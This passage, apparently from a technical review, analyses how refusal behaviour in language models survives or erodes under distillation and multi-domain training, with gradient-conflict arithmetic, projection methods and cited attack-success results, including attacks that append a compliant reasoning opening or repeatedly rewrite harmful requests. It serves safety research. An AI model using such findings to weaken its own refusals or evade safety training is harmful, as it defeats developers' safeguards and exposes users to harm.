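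Gemma still reached 38.9% on SORRY-Bench when the formats were mixed half and half. The damage also depended on the teacher's format. When only the student or only the teacher used the template, Gemma stayed between 16.9% and 18.3%. Budathoki and colleagues call the student's template the main driver, but these numbers fit better with the idea that the damage requires both to use it. The student-only result is still puzzling, because half of the training loss in that condition came from ordinary fine-tuning, which took Gemma to 53.2% without a teacher. Perhaps a teacher given a different format limited how much the student adapted.

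There is also some evidence from larger students. DeepSeek has released several open models that it fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It did this to improve their reasoning, not their safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared such students with the models they were fine-tuned from. In the worst case, the attack success rate against the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 rose from 7.9% to 58.6% on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions.

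Those two figures are not for plain requests, because the researchers had added a sentence to the end of each prompt that imitated the start of a compliant chain of thought. Distillation made two of the Qwen students safer against this attack and left two others about as vulnerable as before, so these results don't fully support Li and colleagues' description of the loss of safety as systematic. Some students started as base models that had never had instruction tuning, so they had few refusals to lose. The scoring also counts a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is unsafe, so a student that has begun to write out its reasoning has more ways to fail.

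### When the teacher supplies the refusals

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested distillation from a teacher that taught only refusals, and found that it compromised safety, even though refusals should be more likely to survive when the teacher teaches nothing else.

The researchers sent about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and fine-tuned three open models, the students, on its replies. OpenAI doesn't reveal o1-mini's token probabilities, so the students learned from the text alone. They were then tested on a different set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, only four of which were in the training set. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid. On this test, o1-mini gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of prompts. The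 table shows the students' unsafe reply rates, in percent.

| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma lost 16.6 points, although it had less than two to gain from its teacher. Training runs with different random seeds averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the loss was not a fluke of one run. Qwen's smaller loss was also consistent across seeds. Llama's was not, but Llama gave fewer safe replies and more invalid ones.

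Zhang and colleagues suspected that the teacher's more elaborate replies caused the problem. When asked about the history of a war, or asked to play an unsavoury character, o1-mini often discussed the subject carefully and without harm. A grading model classed a third of its replies as such "boundary" cases and 57% as simple refusals. A small student could easily miss what makes a careful answer acceptable and learn only that it may discuss these subjects.

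The last column of the table supports this suspicion. When trained on simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before training, and Gemma lost 7 points instead of 16.6. This isn't conclusive, because dropping the other replies also made the training set much smaller, and the comparison includes no student trained on an equally small random sample. The reported scores also don't show whether the improved students had learned to recognise harm or just refused more readily. The only other ability in the comparison is school mathematics. Accuracy there fell by 5 to 8 points when the students trained on all the replies, and removing the boundary cases recovered little or none of that loss.

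The Gemma student in the last column was trained only on plain refusals of risky prompts, yet its rate of harmful replies more than doubled. Zhang and colleagues offer two further explanations that their experiment doesn't test. The student may magnify small weaknesses of its teacher, or narrow training may erase part of what the student's original developers taught it.

Qwen's attack success rate rose partly because the model got better at answering in Swahili. Before distillation, 87% of its replies to the Swahili prompts were invalid (garbled or beside the point). Afterwards, invalid replies were about 10% less common, and unsafe replies rose by a similar amount. The attack success rate alone can't be used to separate this improvement in Swahili from a weaker tendency to refuse.

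A different way of distilling refusals has done better. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and then answers. Developers then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune a student on the reasoning and answer, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tried this with seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They filtered the teachers' answers with a separate safety model before training.

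In another attack, tested on two of these students, a language model kept rewriting a harmful request to get the student to comply. The attack succeeded on 68% of requests against the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B and on 18% after deliberative alignment. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the rate fell only from 88% to 68%.

Both teams fine-tuned their students on text from a single teacher, but Zhang and colleagues' students mostly became less safe, while the two students in the other study became safer. Missing reasoning may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues' students saw only o1-mini's conclusions because OpenAI hides its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also trained on o1-mini's replies without filtering out mistakes. But the two studies used different languages, prompts and attacks too, so comparing them can't show which of these differences mattered.

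Deliberative alignment doesn't close the gap between student and teacher. Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer, and the gap remained after a further round of reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student also lost about half its score on general tests when it was trained on the reasoning of a weaker, 1.5-billion-parameter model.

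Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers from the distilled students for each harmful prompt. For many prompts where the first answer was unsafe, more than half of the answers were safe, so the students had learned to refuse, but not consistently. When they answered unsafely, their token probabilities were closer than usual to those of the same model before distillation. The researchers infer that unsafe answers are a remnant of the original model's behaviour.

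They used this to pick whichever of the eight answers had an internal representation least like the original model's. Attack success fell by 28% to 35% in relative terms, depending on the test, while choosing at random made almost no difference. The method also lowered scores by 8% in school mathematics and 11% on a test of general knowledge. Another explanation for the result is that the method may simply favour answers that sound like the new training, since an answer that reasons at length about safety policy will differ from anything the original model would have written. Either way, the result shows that the student could still produce the original behaviour.

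### Openings that the teacher never writes

Training a student on a teacher's finished text could leave such remnants in place. A safe teacher almost never begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure, here are", so the student learns that this opening is unlikely. But the training text also contains almost no examples of how to continue safely from those words. If the student does produce that opening, it will probably continue much as it would have before distillation.

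In on-policy training, the student itself sometimes writes "Sure, here are". If the teacher would break off and refuse at that point, the student learns to do the same.

The difference between off-policy and on-policy students may not show up in testing until they are trained further. Suppose that two students each begin their response by complying on 0.5% of harmful prompts. After such an opening, the student trained off-policy gives a harmful answer 95% of the time, and the one trained on-policy does so 30% of the time. Their attack success rates are then 0.475% and 0.15%, which would be hard to distinguish with a test of a few hundred prompts. If later training on mathematics, where every answer is helpful, raises the share of compliant openings to 16% and changes nothing else, the attack success rates rise to 15.2% and 4.8%.

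These numbers are made up, but they resemble what Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, measured.

### On-policy and off-policy distillation compared

Most language models first learn from web text and get their safety training afterwards. The teacher in this experiment, SafeLM-1.7B, had safety built into its pretraining from the start. Its developers rewrote the moderately unsafe pages in its training text as safer ones with more context, and turned the worst pages into refusals and educational articles. The main student, SmolLM2-1.7B, is the same size and had ordinary pretraining.

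Shang and colleagues had the student write two continuations, of up to 256 tokens each, for every prompt they took from the teacher's rewritten text. At every position, they computed the reverse KL over the student's 16 most probable tokens. This term made up 70% of the loss, and the other 30% came from ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, which kept the student able to follow instructions. In the off-policy version, the teacher generated the text instead.

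The researchers then fine-tuned every model for one epoch on GSM8K, a harmless set of school math problems. They measured attack success before and after, averaged over four sets of harmful requests. The last column below shows average accuracy on four tests of general ability before this fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Attack success before mathematics | Attack success after mathematics | General ability |
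|---|---|---|---|
| The safety-pretrained model itself, tuned for chat | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| Student with no teacher | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| Student of an ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| Student of the safety-pretrained teacher, off-policy | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| Student of the safety-pretrained teacher, on-policy | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

Before the mathematics, the two students of the safety-pretrained teacher were practically identical. Both failed on no prompts in three of the four collections. On the fourth, HarmBench, the on-policy student failed on 0.62% of prompts and the off-policy student on 1.25%, or two failures against four if the test used the usual 320 prompts. A developer who tested only at this stage would conclude that it makes no difference who writes the training text.

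After one epoch of training on mathematics, the off-policy student failed three times as often as the on-policy student. The gap appeared on all four prompt collections and was widest on TDC, where the off-policy student failed 26% of the time and the on-policy student 8%. Taken together, the differences are too large to come from the choice of prompts, but the table gives only one figure per method, so it doesn't show how much the results might vary between training runs.

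The middle row matters most for MOPD because its teacher had ordinary safety training. Developers such as Xiaomi make their safety specialists by training an existing model further, so those specialists are closer to this teacher than to SafeLM. The student that learned on-policy from this teacher did no better after the mathematics training than the student with no teacher. Shang and colleagues describe safety learned late in training as shallow. If such a teacher can't recover from a compliant opening either, its feedback won't help a student that has written one. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that on-policy training alone did not make refusals last.

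The student did not inherit the teacher's weakness in other subjects. SafeLM, the teacher, scored 5% on the school mathematics test even after tuning for chat, and the on-policy student scored 31%. The off-policy student also kept nearly all of its general ability, so on-policy training is probably not the reason. The ordinary fine-tuning term in the loss helped preserve that ability. When the researchers removed the term for a larger student, its general ability dropped by about 4 points and its refusals became less durable.

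The off-policy version minimised forward KL rather than reverse KL, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training on the student's own text from the effect of the loss. The ordinary fine-tuning data also included safety examples, which alone brought the student with no teacher down to 2.58%, so we can't tell much from the low rates in the first column about how many refusals came from the teacher.

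Shang and colleagues have some direct evidence for the mechanism. They found places where the original student had continued a harmful prompt with a harmful word and measured how much less probable each training method had made that word. On-policy distillation suppressed the words almost as strongly as safety pretraining did, while off-policy distillation suppressed them much less. But they show only five words, chosen because both on-policy distillation and safety pretraining suppressed them strongly, which favours the on-policy student. The evidence would be more convincing if they showed all the words, or measured how often each student recovers after they start its answer with a compliant phrase.

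Even the on-policy student acquired only some of its teacher's resistance, and remained far less resistant than the teacher. The researchers repeated the final training with some of the mathematics problems replaced by harmful questions and answers. With 10% harmful data, the on-policy student's attack success rate was 51%, compared with 57% for the student with no teacher. From 20% upwards, the two students no longer differed meaningfully, while the safety-pretrained teacher was still at 23%.

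Refusals also transferred, at least in part, to students from another model family, which splits text into different tokens. The researchers matched the stretches of text covered by the two models' tokens, then compared probabilities. After mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student had an attack success rate of 11.9%, compared with 16.7% without a teacher. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the rates were 11.6% and 18.7%. When a cruder method paired tokens by position, the smaller student's rate was 23.6%, higher than without a teacher. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, had poor results with an unrelated mathematics teacher.

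### Model size and the choice of test

Gemma-2-2B, which became less safe while training only on refusals, is still the clearest case of safety loss without a competing task. To test whether this was a weakness of very small models, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on all of o1-mini's replies with larger students. Harmful replies rose by 8.4 points in Llama-2-13B, 6.8 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 in Qwen3-14B. These increases are smaller than in Gemma-2-2B, and model family seems to matter at least as much as size. There is very little evidence above 14 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama is a single case, tested under a particular attack and trained on reasoning data. None of the students here is close in size to MiMo-V2-Flash.

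Many of the experiments also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. LoRA probably didn't cause the losses. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma-2-2B's weights instead, the model gave harmful replies to 19.8% of prompts, close to the 21.6% with LoRA.

The choice of test makes a bigger difference. In Budathoki and colleagues' experiment, distillation in the chat template raised Gemma's attack success rate by 35 points on SORRY-Bench and 8 on HarmBench, and LLaMA's by 4 and 28. Gemma therefore looks more fragile on SORRY-Bench and LLaMA on HarmBench, and it may be that neither is more fragile overall. Shang and colleagues' on-policy student failed on 5.2% of prompts after the mathematics training, and on 21.4% of another collection scored by a different grader. The student with no teacher failed on 14.2% and 38.4%. The on-policy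 student failed less often on both collections, but both students' failure rates were much higher on the second.

None of these studies reports over-refusal in its main results. Most check that the student can still do mathematics or follow instructions, but a model could pass those tests while refusing every question about medicines or locks. The students that became safer may therefore also have started refusing more harmless requests.

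Distillation from a safety specialist could, by itself, leave an MOPD student refusing less often than the specialist, or even less often than the student did before distillation. On-policy training probably makes a large immediate loss less likely, since both on-policy students of the same size had low attack success rates at first. But after both trained on mathematics, one retained much more of its refusal behavior than the other, and an MOPD student trains on mathematics and refusal in the same batches.

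## How do conflicting gradients from other tasks weaken a learned behaviour?

All the domains in an MOPD batch train the same weights, and each training step moves them against the average of the domains' gradients. If the coding gradient is large and points partly against the safety gradient, the step can weaken refusals even though the batch contains safety prompts and a good safety teacher scores the answers.

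### One training step with two weights

A model with only two weights might have a safety gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a coding gradient of $(-2.4, 1.8)$. The coding gradient is three times as long. Their inner product is −2.4, so they conflict, and their cosine is −0.8.

A small step of size $\eta$ against a direction $d$ changes a loss with gradient $g$ by about $-\eta\,(g\cdot d)$. The plain average of the safety and coding gradients is $(-0.7, 0.9)$, and its inner product with the safety gradient is −0.7. A step against this average therefore raises the safety loss by about $0.7\eta$ and lowers the coding loss by about $3.3\eta$.

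Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a remedy called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". When two gradients conflict, PCGrad subtracts from each one the part that points against the other:

$$g_i'=g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j$$

Here PCGrad changes the safety gradient to $(0.36, 0.48)$ and the coding gradient to $(0, 1.8)$, so their average is $(0.18, 1.14)$. PCGrad doesn't change gradients that don't conflict.

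A one-sided projection alters only the coding gradient and keeps the safety gradient at $(1, 0)$. The average is then $(0.5, 0.9)$.

| Method | Average gradient | Change in safety loss | Change in coding loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−0.7, 0.9) | +0.70η | −3.30η |
| PCGrad | (0.18, 1.14) | −0.18η | −1.62η |
| One-sided projection | (0.5, 0.9) | −0.50η | −0.42η |

Under both projections, the altered coding gradient is perpendicular to the safety gradient, so a very small step along it doesn't affect the safety loss. PCGrad protects safety less because it also removes the part of the safety gradient that would hurt coding. This leaves safety with a fraction $1-\cos^2\phi$ of the progress it would have made without the coding data, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. In the example, safety keeps 36% of that progress under PCGrad and all of it under the one-sided method.

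This protection reduces coding progress from 3.3 to 0.42, about an eighth of its earlier value, because the uncut safety gradient still opposes the coding gradient. If the safety gradient were twice as long, the one-sided step would raise the coding loss by $0.78\eta$. A developer who treats refusals as a constraint might accept that, but one who wants the best average score would probably prefer PCGrad.

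### Why the shorter gradient loses

As Yu and colleagues point out, conflict isn't harmful by itself. The plain average still lowers the sum of the two losses, by $2.6\eta$ in the example. Safety suffers because its gradient is the shorter one. When both domains have equal weight, a step along the average raises the safety loss if

$$\cos\phi<-\frac{\lVert g_s\rVert}{\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

where $g_s$ is the safety gradient and $g_c$ the coding gradient. If they have equal lengths, this can never happen. If the coding gradient is three times as long, any cosine below −1/3 is enough.

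Conflicting gradients can therefore most easily weaken refusals that the student has almost learned. In the earlier example with two tokens, the safety teacher's push weakened about seventyfold as the student went from refusing 60% of the time to 97%. If the safety gradient shrank that much while the coding gradient stayed the same length, the threshold would move from −1/3 to about −0.005, and almost any conflict would be enough to weaken the refusal.

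The safety gradient grows again as refusals weaken, so the refusal rate is more likely to settle at a lower level than to collapse. Suppose the other domains exert a constant downward push of 0.1 on the log-odds of refusing, in the units of that example. The two pushes balance when the student refuses about 92% of the time, compared with 98% for its teacher. The student would stay there however long training continued, and would fail to refuse nearly four times as often as the teacher. In practice, the opposing push would probably fade as the student learned the other domains.

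Yu and colleagues add a third condition, high curvature, which means the gradient changes quickly as the weights move. A step can then help the dominant task less, and hurt the weaker task more, than expected from the gradients.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that adding safety data to the training mixture did not prevent damage to the model's safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless data, without a teacher, and measured the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

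| Training data | Method | Before | 5 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (code) | Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.5 | 28.5 | 45.0 |
| Database queries (code) | Safety examples mixed in | 1.5 | 20.0 | 38.5 |
| School mathematics | Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.5 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| School mathematics | Safety examples mixed in | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The safety examples slowed the loss of safe behaviour but didn't stop it. Even with the best of the four defences tested, which concentrates on the first few tokens of a safe reply, attack success reached 25% after 20 epochs of training on code. Most developers would train for far fewer epochs, so the final column probably overstates the usual risk.

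Zhang and colleagues found that safety gradients lie in a few directions, while gradients for mathematics and code spread over many more, and that the two often oppose each other. They attribute the weakening of safety behaviour to these properties.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no conflict between the gradient for a user's task and the gradient for safety when the data was harmless. The cosine between them was 0.02. It became negative only when the data included harmful examples, falling to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was.

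The two findings may both be right, since the tasks differed. Yi and colleagues' default task was classifying 1,000 texts as positive or negative, while Zhang and colleagues used tens of thousands of database queries. A single cosine for the whole model can also hide conflicting gradients in individual layers. Even when the cosine is near zero, a much longer task gradient can outweigh the safety gradient. At a cosine of −0.05, the averaged step raises the safety loss once the task gradient is more than twenty times as long as the safety gradient.

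### Conflict between teachers in MOPD

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, tested for conflict in MOPD itself. They trained Qwen3 students with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on combinations of mathematics, code and medicine, with 10,000 prompts per domain in the paired runs. They also trained a student on each teacher alone, so their results measure negative transfer directly. The table gives the larger student's average accuracy in percent. ROAD MOPD is their own method.

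| Training | Mathematics | Code | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 15.37 | 52.97 | 41.01 |
| One teacher alone | 44.27 | 60.91 | 47.90 |
| Plain MOPD, mathematics and code | 46.12 | 61.24 | – |
| Plain MOPD, mathematics and medicine | 45.97 | – | 39.45 |
| Plain MOPD, code and medicine | – | 60.53 | 40.75 |
| Plain MOPD, all three | 46.98 | 61.26 | 41.03 |
| ROAD MOPD, mathematics and code | 47.73 | 63.07 | – |
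| ROAD MOPD, mathematics and medicine | 47.60 | – | 48.23 |
| ROAD MOPD, code and medicine | – | 63.02 | 47.75 |
| ROAD MOPD, all three | 47.29 | 62.94 | 48.45 |

The student did slightly better at mathematics and code when it learned them together than when it learned each alone. When it learned medicine together with mathematics, it lost all the improvement that the medical teacher alone had produced. Its medical score was 8.45 points lower than that of the student taught only by the medical teacher, and 1.56 points lower than before distillation. The smaller student's medical scores also fell to within a point of their level before distillation.

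The gradients followed the same pattern. Relatively few layers had conflicting gradients when the student learned mathematics and code together, but many did when it learned medicine alongside either one, and the share of layers with conflicts grew later in training.

This is a correlation, and conflict alone can't explain why only medicine suffered, since the inner product of two gradients is the same in both directions. A difference in gradient length could. The teachers' origins may matter too. The mathematics and code teachers were built from Qwen3-4B, the same model as the larger student, while the medical teacher came from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Some of the conflict may therefore come from the medical teacher's unfamiliar way of writing rather than from medicine as a subject. A safety specialist that started as a copy of the student's own checkpoint wouldn't have that disadvantage.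 The paper on Open-MOPD, a variant that balances how much training each domain gets, also presents evidence that conflict is not the main cause of such losses.

#### The agreement score

In ROAD MOPD, the other teachers score each answer as well as the routed teacher, and training uses their scores to adjust the routed teacher's signal. For each token that the student wrote, Tian and colleagues compare two teachers' log probabilities with those of a frozen reference, the student before distillation:

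$$s_t=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_t^{\,r}-\ell_t^{\,\mathrm{ref}}}{\tau}\right)\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_t^{\,a}-\ell_t^{\,\mathrm{ref}}}{\tau}\right),\qquad \lambda_t=1+\rho\,s_t$$

The log probabilities $\ell_t^{\,r}$, $\ell_t^{\,a}$ and $\ell_t^{\,\mathrm{ref}}$ come from the routed teacher, the other teacher and the reference. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and $\tau$ and $\rho$ are settings. The score $s_t$ is positive if both teachers would move the token's probability in the same direction, and negative if they would move it in opposite directions. The multiplier $\lambda_t$, which stays between 0.5 and 1.5, strengthens or weakens the routed teacher's correction.

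Tian and colleagues didn't include a safety teacher, and the agreement score could do harm if one were added. In the earlier example, the student refuses a request with probability 0.60 and the safety teacher refuses it with probability 0.98. Suppose a coding teacher refuses it with probability only 0.40, because its own training weakened its refusals. The two teachers then disagree about both tokens. With $\tau$ and $\rho$ set to 1, the multiplier for "comply" is 0.62, and the safety teacher's correction of that token shrinks from −3.0 to −1.85. With these weaker corrections, the student would end training refusing about 93% of the time instead of 98%, so it would comply more than three times as often as its safety teacher.

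A developer could keep the other teachers from weakening the safety teacher's signal by leaving them out when the prompt is harmful.

#### The projection and its floor

ROAD MOPD also projects gradients, separately for each block of weights. It computes one gradient from the routed teacher and another from a second teacher given the same answers. If the gradients conflict, it removes the part of the first that opposes the second, as the one-sided projection does. But when they are nearly opposite, removing that whole part would leave almost no gradient to learn from. Tian and colleagues therefore require the first gradient to keep a minimum fraction of its original length, and remove only as much conflict as that minimum allows.

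In the two-weight example, full projection shortens the coding gradient from 3 to 1.8, or 60% of its length. A floor of 80% limits the shortening to 2.4, which leaves a gradient of about $(-1.59, 1.8)$ and removes a third of the conflict. Averaging this with the safety gradient gives $(-0.29, 0.9)$, so the safety loss still rises. The floor preserves learning on the current task at the expense of the behaviour that the projection is meant to protect.

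When the student answers a coding prompt, the second gradient would reflect how the safety teacher would have written that code. A harmless coding prompt contains nothing to refuse, so the projection may protect the teacher's coding style but not its refusals. Tian and colleagues note that differences in style, knowledge or confidence can shape this gradient.

#### What ROAD MOPD achieved

ROAD MOPD scored 5.6 to 8.8 points higher in medicine than plain MOPD across both student sizes and both pairings with medicine. With it, the larger student recovered to about the level of a student trained by the medical teacher alone, and the smaller one slightly exceeded that level. ROAD MOPD also had the highest average over the two domains in every pairing, although another method scored about a point higher in mathematics and code with the smaller student.

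The projection contributed less than these gains suggest. When Tian and colleagues removed it and kept the agreement score, the larger student lost only 0.12 points in medicine in the pairing with mathematics and 0.88 in the pairing with code. When they kept the projection and removed the agreement score, it lost 0.49 and 0.29 points. Either part alone therefore protected medicine nearly as well as both together. The floor mainly helped the other subject. Full projection, without a floor, improved medicine by 0.17 points in the pairing with mathematics but lowered mathematics by 1.8 points.

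They also compared their projection with PCGrad, which uses each domain's gradient on its own prompts. Their method scored higher on average in all four domains, by 0.18 to 2.12 points. In that comparison, the gradients from separate prompts mostly didn't conflict on average, but two teachers' gradients on the same answer often did. This makes it harder to attribute the loss in medicine to conflict between the domains' own gradients.

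### Training on the domains in turn

A developer can also keep the gradients separate instead of averaging them. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this, CaMOPD, which starts from a model that has specialized in one domain and lost some general ability. The original open model teaches the student what it lost, and a frozen copy of the specialized model helps it keep its speciality. The recovery and preservation gradients had a negative inner product for most of training.

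CaMOPD alternates three steps on general prompts with one on domain prompts. In each step, it keeps only the prompts on which student and teacher differ most. For recovery, it counts differences in either direction, but for preservation it counts only tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. It also doubles the teacher's signal in the recovery steps.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for role-play, which cut its average on general tests from 53.4 to 30.9. Plain MOPD raised the average to 43.8, while CaMOPD raised it to 49.1, recovering 81% of the loss. The role-play score rose from 41.1 to 42.9 under plain MOPD and to 45.0 under CaMOPD.

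Alternating between coding and safety steps can't by itself remove a conflict. In the two-weight example, a full coding step raises the safety loss by $2.4\eta$, and a full safety step then lowers it by $\eta$. The net rise of $1.4\eta$ is the same as after two averaged steps. Alternating can still help because the next preservation step uses a gradient computed at the student's updated weights. If the coding step has damaged refusals, the new safety gradient is larger and corrects more. The choice of prompts and the extra recovery steps may also explain part of the gain.

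Chen and colleagues' set-up resembles a pipeline that relies on an earlier checkpoint to protect refusals. Their student begins as an exact copy of the teacher used to preserve its speciality, so that teacher provides no correction until other training has changed the student. With a schedule of three steps to one, the student takes three steps of other training before the first correction. Role-play and medical skills survived this schedule in their experiments, but they didn't measure refusals.

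### Conflict from one token to the next

Two signals can also conflict within a single answer. Xiaomi, for example, adds a reward for correct answers to the teacher's signal. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of combination, using as the teacher a frozen copy of the student that is given the correct solution. The reward reinforces every token in a successful answer equally. The teacher's signal varies from token to token and may discourage some tokens that the reward reinforces.

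The inner product of the gradient from the reward and the gradient from the teacher was negative at about 40% of positions, meaning the two conflicted there. Two unrelated signals would conflict about half of the time, so this is less conflict than chance would produce. But positive and negative positions can cancel, so an inner product for the whole answer can hide the conflict.

Jiang and colleagues found that unequal length did more damage. The reward gradient was up to 13,000 times as long as the teacher's. They derive the condition under which the reward makes the student move away from the teacher:

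$$\cos\phi<-\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,\kappa}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher's loss, $1-\alpha$ is the weight on the reward, and $\kappa$ is the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the teacher's gradient. With equal weights and $\kappa=3$, this is the threshold of −1/3 from the coding example. At $\kappa=13{,}000$, a cosine of −0.0001 would be enough.

Over longer runs, the imbalance could ruin training. When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on school mathematics, the methods that simply added the teacher and reward signals collapsed by step 500. Jiang and colleagues' methods remained stable. They first bring the gradients to comparable sizes, then drop or weaken the teacher's signal wherever it conflicts with the reward. Weakening the teacher's signal makes sense if the reward is reliable. It could be the wrong choice for a safety teacher,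 because a reward for finishing a task might override the teacher in the cases where it would have refused.

Even without a reward, the update for a single token can push the student in the wrong direction. Suppose that a safety teacher opens its refusals in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the student uses the first one half of the time. Whenever the student samples that opening, the update makes it less likely, although it is the teacher's most likely choice. Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, filter out such updates by comparing the teacher's probability for the token with a typical probability, calculated from how spread out the teacher's probabilities are. Here the typical probability is about 0.34, which is below the opening's 0.4, so the filter drops the update. In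 the same kind of recovery task that Chen and colleagues used, their full method improved the general average over plain MOPD by 4.48% for role-play and 7.86% for medicine. They credit part of this to a second change, which gives the student more varied answers to learn from.

### Projection used to protect safety

The closest tests of projection on refusals come from ordinary fine-tuning, not from distillation with several specialists. Yi and colleagues' method, SafeGrad, applies the one-sided projection from the example to the gradient of the user's task. The safety gradient comes from a loss that keeps the model's probabilities on 100 safety prompts close to the original model's, so the original model serves as a safety teacher.

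Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad by deliberately including harmful examples as 5% to 25% of the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma-3-4B, an average of 49.36% of replies to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 4.02% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the user's task fell only from 94.29% to 93.71%. When the task was school mathematics, SafeGrad reduced unsafe replies from 33.22% to 3.80% and raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.2%.

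SafeGrad's low unsafe rate may be due as much to its teacher, the original model, as to gradient projection. With 20% harmful data, SafeGrad's unsafe rate was 4.4%. When Yi and colleagues kept the projection but trained on written refusals instead of the original model's probabilities, the rate was 11.7%. Mixing written refusals into the user's data without projection gave 32.7%. The difference between 32.7% and 11.7% doesn't isolate the effect of projection, because SafeGrad also uses a separate safety batch at every step. The full method used nearly four times as much memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning.

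Zhang and colleagues found that safety gradients occupy few directions. They use this finding in a similar method, safety-preserving fine-tuning, which removes the parts of the task gradient that oppose those directions. They estimate the main direction from a single safety example and report that the method recovers nearly all of the original model's safety. The method would be easy to add to distillation because it needs so little data, but one example would have to represent every kind of harm.

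*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, which instead projects the safety gradient so that safety training doesn't damage other skills.

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. Niu and colleagues first run 1,000 ordinary prompts on common sense, mathematics and code through the model, and collect the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. If a change $\Delta$ to the weights satisfies $\Delta K=0$, then

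$$(W+\Delta)K=WK$$

and the layer treats all those inputs exactly as before. The changes that satisfy this condition form the null space. If ordinary prompts only ever produced inputs of the form $(a, 0)$, for instance, safety training could freely change the weights that multiply the second number. In real models almost every direction gets some use, so Niu and colleagues treat a direction as free when the ordinary inputs barely use it.

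They then trained two models by reinforcement learning on about 11,000 safety prompts, using rewards from a separate safety model. The first two columns below show attack success before and after training, and the others show accuracy, all in percent.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | School mathematics | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.5 → 0.2 | 34.2 → 16.8 | 75.4 → 76.4 | 13.4 → 13.4 |
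| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 → 0.5 | 41.9 → 19.5 | 81.7 → 82.0 | 24.1 → 24.1 |

Reinforcement learning without the projection also made the models safe, but badly damaged their other skills. A standard penalty for drifting from the original model protected those skills but left the models much less safe. NSPO largely avoided both problems. Its largest drop on the general tests was 2.9 points, for Llama on an instruction-following test. None of those tests measures over-refusal.

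In an MOPD pipeline, NSPO would fit the second stage, when developers train the safety specialist. To protect refusals in the third stage, they would have to reverse the method, collecting the layer inputs that harmful prompts produce and preventing mathematics and coding updates from changing how the layers respond to them. This could also block useful updates, because harmful prompts share most of their words and grammar with harmless ones. Niu and colleagues found that collecting inputs from more prompts protected general skills better but limited how much safety could improve. The reversed method might face a similar trade-off between protecting refusals and learning mathematics and code.

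### What a projection cannot guarantee

Projecting an update against the current safety gradient protects the safety loss only if the step is extremely small. Suppose that the safety loss is $(x^2+y^2)/2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two weights, and the model starts at a distance of 1 from the point where the loss is zero. Each coding step has length 0.1 and is exactly at right angles to the current safety gradient. By Pythagoras, each step adds 0.01 to the squared distance. The first step raises the loss by 1%, and after a hundred steps the loss has doubled, even though every projection was exact. Safety training in the same batches could pull the weights back if its gradient were strong enough. Smaller steps would also reduce the drift.

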